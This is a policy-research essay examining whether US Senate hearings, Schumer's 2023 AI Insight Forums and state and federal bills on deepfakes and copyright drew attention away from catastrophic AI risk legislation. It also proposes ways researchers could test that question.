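Hearings are a more direct measure of how government bodies spent their time. In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

Seventeen of those witnesses testified at the first five hearings. Eight worked for technology companies, among them Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Five were professors, two of whom Leach classes as partly from industry. The other four were a state election official and three representatives of publishers and broadcasters. No performer, author or creative union testified at these hearings. The hearing on deepfakes concerned elections, and three of its four witnesses ran companies that make or detect synthetic media.

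Creative workers and AI researchers testified before different Senate subcommittees. The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property held a hearing on AI and copyright on July 12, 2023, where Karla Ortiz testified. The hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2023), includes written submissions from SAG-AFTRA and a songwriters' group. FKA twigs spoke at the same subcommittee's April 2024 hearing on the NO FAKES Act (Iyer, *Transcript*, 2024). Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI, testified before the privacy and technology subcommittee later in July 2023.

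This looks like the separate tracks hypothesis, in which each topic has its own committee and witnesses, although some senators worked on both topics. Leach quotes Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar, two sponsors of the NO FAKES Act, from the Oversight of AI hearings. A senator who sits on both subcommittees has limited time and probably relies on the same few technology advisers for both. Any competition between the topics is more likely to have happened in those senators' offices than in the hearing schedule.

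Leach argues that the technology industry's promises about the future pushed present harms aside. Witnesses from technology companies repeatedly said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that America had to lead. Senators largely accepted these claims. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The same promises also weakened the case for strict rules on catastrophic risk, so the industry's optimism may have drawn more attention away from creators and safety researchers than the two groups drew from each other.

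### The Senate's nine private forums

The best side-by-side comparison comes from the autumn of 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI with outside experts. More than 150 people took part. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) recorded attendance at most of the meetings and what was discussed, and the senators later published the full guest lists.

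| Forum in 2023 | Creative unions present | Catastrophe a set topic |
|---|---|---|
| September 13: opening session | Writers Guild | No |
| October 24: innovation | None | No |
| November 1: workforce | None | No |
| November 1: high-impact uses | None | No |
| November 8: elections | None | No |
| November 8: privacy and liability | None | No |
| November 29: transparency and copyright | SAG-AFTRA, IATSE, NewsGuild | No |
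| December 6: risk and "doomsday scenarios" | None | Yes |
| December 6: national security | None | No |

No actors' or writers' union attended Schumer's workforce forum on November 1, even though Hollywood's actors were still on strike, partly over AI. Unions of electricians, nurses, hotel workers and grocery workers did attend. Schumer's office had put the creative unions in the session on copyright, which may have made it harder for other workers to see a contract like the actors' as something they could ask for too.

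Schumer's sessions divided time fairly evenly between doomsday scenarios and the issues of copyright and likeness. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) explained that the November 29 session would last three hours because it combined two possible discussions of an hour and a half each. Copyright and likeness therefore had about an hour and a half. The session on doomsday scenarios had about two hours, one for the risks and one for solutions.

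On November 29 the main argument was between entertainment workers and their employers. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland asked for a federal right to one's voice and likeness and endorsed the NO FAKES draft, while the Motion Picture Association wanted stronger free speech protections before it would support the bill. IATSE, the union of stage and film crews, told the senators that AI was an existential threat to certain entertainment jobs. None of the ten subjects Miller lists for that afternoon concerned catastrophe.

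A week later, Schumer opened the doomsday session by asking 17 participants to state, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the odds that very capable AI would end in disaster or go well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the extinction-risk-focused Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a number in double digits. Russell rejected the premise because people can still decide what happens. He also noticed that the participants who answered zero were almost exactly those with money at stake.

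Deepfakes, one of the performers' concerns, came up at the December 6 doomsday session. One guest ran Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, and some participants argued that dealing with discrimination and disinformation now would help prevent larger disasters. The performers' session did not discuss catastrophic risks. The creative unions had an indirect link to the December 6 session through the AFL-CIO, the labor federation that includes SAG-AFTRA and IATSE, which had a representative there.

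Besides the four hosts, five senators attended at least part of the copyright session, and two attended the doomsday session. Alex Padilla was the only non-host at both. This weakly suggests that the creators' subject appealed to more senators, but the copyright session also covered transparency, and the doomsday session competed with another forum that day. Miller notes that the doomsday session drew more guests and congressional staff than usual.

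### What came out of the forums

Axios' *AI Insight Forums in review* (2023) concluded in December that it was not much clearer how Congress would handle AI than it had been six months earlier. In May 2024 the forums' four hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for the Senate's committees. It suggested that committees consider whether a law was needed against unauthorized copies of people's voices and faces and, on copyright, whether AI developers should have to disclose their training data.

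The section on AI risk was longer but just as tentative. It called for companies to test their systems and hold back any that could not meet industry standards. It also recommended that committees work out when the government should require testing before release, and that they base any rules on what a system can do. The firmest request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defense.

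The forums gave creators and safety researchers little more than a request that committees consider their concerns further, so neither group could have gained much at the other's expense. If the forums had produced a strong plan on digital replicas and nothing on catastrophic risk, that would have been reasonable evidence that creators' concerns had diverted attention from safety, but they didn't.

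### Turning an old test around

A test published around the end of 2023 examined the opposite accusation, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It used four public records to check whether present harms received less attention after the extinction warnings that spring. The same records could show whether catastrophic risk received less attention after the creators' complaints.

| Record | What happened to present harms in 2023 | The reverse question, for 2023 to 2026 |
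|---|---|---|
| Laws and policy | President Biden's October executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs | Do bills on catastrophic risk lose sponsors or hearing dates when bills on replicas and deepfakes multiply? |
| Google searches | Interest in critics of present harms mostly held steady or rose | Do searches for AI extinction fall below what general interest in AI predicts after a celebrity scandal? |
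| Followers on X | Several critics gained followers faster than before | Do safety groups gain followers more slowly in those weeks? |
| Funding | The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five | Do foundations move money from safety groups to artists' groups? |

Overall, the 2023 records gave little support to the accusation. The British summit on AI safety that November was one exception, as three of its four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers. The organizers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and lost jobs.

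The other exception was copyright. The test used a simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022, adjusted for general interest in AI on the assumption that it raises searches for everything related to AI. After that adjustment, a rise of one standard deviation (a typical swing) in searches about extinction went with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in searches for "copyright". For most other topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

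This is the only result that bears directly on creative workers, and it is weak. People search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI, and searches for it were higher after the extinction warnings than before them. The direction of influence is also an assumption of the model. A negative link between the two searches could mean that extinction drew people away from copyright, that copyright drew them away from extinction, or that some other event affected both.

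Researchers would have to adapt the method to test the reverse, whether scandals draw attention away from extinction risk. Searches for "AI extinction" have been so low for most of the period that a scandal could hardly reduce them, so news stories would be a better measure. Follower counts are easy to collect, but X changed its owner, rules and audience during these years. Counting only the followers of safety groups' own accounts would also miss much of their audience. ControlAI, for example, reached far more people through paid collaborations than on its own channel.

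Funding is the least promising test of whether the two sides competed, because they rarely asked the same people for money. Unions rely on their members' dues, and record companies pay for much of the lobbying on digital replicas. Safety groups depend more on foundations and wealthy donors. When money did move between the two sides, it went from safety groups to creative workers, as when the Future of Life Institute funded online creators.

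The legislative record would be the most useful source, since it now covers four years. Researchers could compare the number of bills on replicas and deepfakes with the fate of bills on catastrophic risk in each state legislature and session. They would have to account for how much AI legislation each state considers overall, because California is likely to have many of both. Only a handful of bills on catastrophic risk exist so far, which makes any statistical result fragile, so researchers may learn more from reading the history of each one than from running a regression.

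### Did the easier bills use up the time?

The argument for diversion is that lawmakers have limited time and limited willingness to fight, so they pass the popular bill first and then feel they have dealt with AI. Some evidence supports this, including Newsom's veto message and Congress's failure to follow the TAKE IT DOWN Act with a law on catastrophic risk.

Lawmakers passed the sexual deepfake bills almost without dissent, so those bills did not need weeks of debate that might have gone to frontier AI. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, in the same session as the digital replica laws, so those laws didn't stop legislators from reaching it.

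If any creators' bill used up attention that safety bills needed, it was most likely the NO FAKES Act, which has taken three years of hearings, redrafting and negotiation. But the safety bills had their own opponents, and AI companies would have fought SB 1047 even if no actor had ever complained about AI.

### Did the creators' bills bring new people into AI policy?

Attention to deepfakes may lead to attention to other AI risks, because a deepfake bill can be a legislator's first contact with AI. A senator working on one might hire an adviser who understands the technology, meet researchers, and be better prepared for a bill on more dangerous systems. Marsha Blackburn, the most promising example, sponsored the NO FAKES Act and then proposed a federal program to study loss of control over AI. But her later package with the White House apparently left the program out, so her interest may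 have been shallow.

Klobuchar fits this pattern less well. She joined the September 2026 talks on a catastrophic risk bill, but she came to AI policy through elections, introducing a bill on AI in political advertising in May 2023, five months before the NO FAKES draft. Cruz was in the same talks, but his committee chairmanship would have put him there anyway.

Researchers could check this by looking up the first AI bill sponsored by each legislator who has sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk since 2023. If many began with replicas or sexual deepfakes, amplification would look more likely, particularly among those whose committee jobs didn't already involve technology. But almost any active legislator has by now sponsored something on deepfakes, so researchers would need a comparison group. A better test would be whether legislators who sponsored deepfake bills early, in 2023 or 2024,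 were more likely to back safety bills later than colleagues from the same party and committees who did not.

Staff may matter more than legislators, but they are harder to trace because legislative records name a bill's sponsors and not the aide who drafted it. Interviews with the aides who worked on NO FAKES and SB 1047 could establish whether they applied anything they learned from the first bill to the second, or whether they were too busy with one to work on the other.
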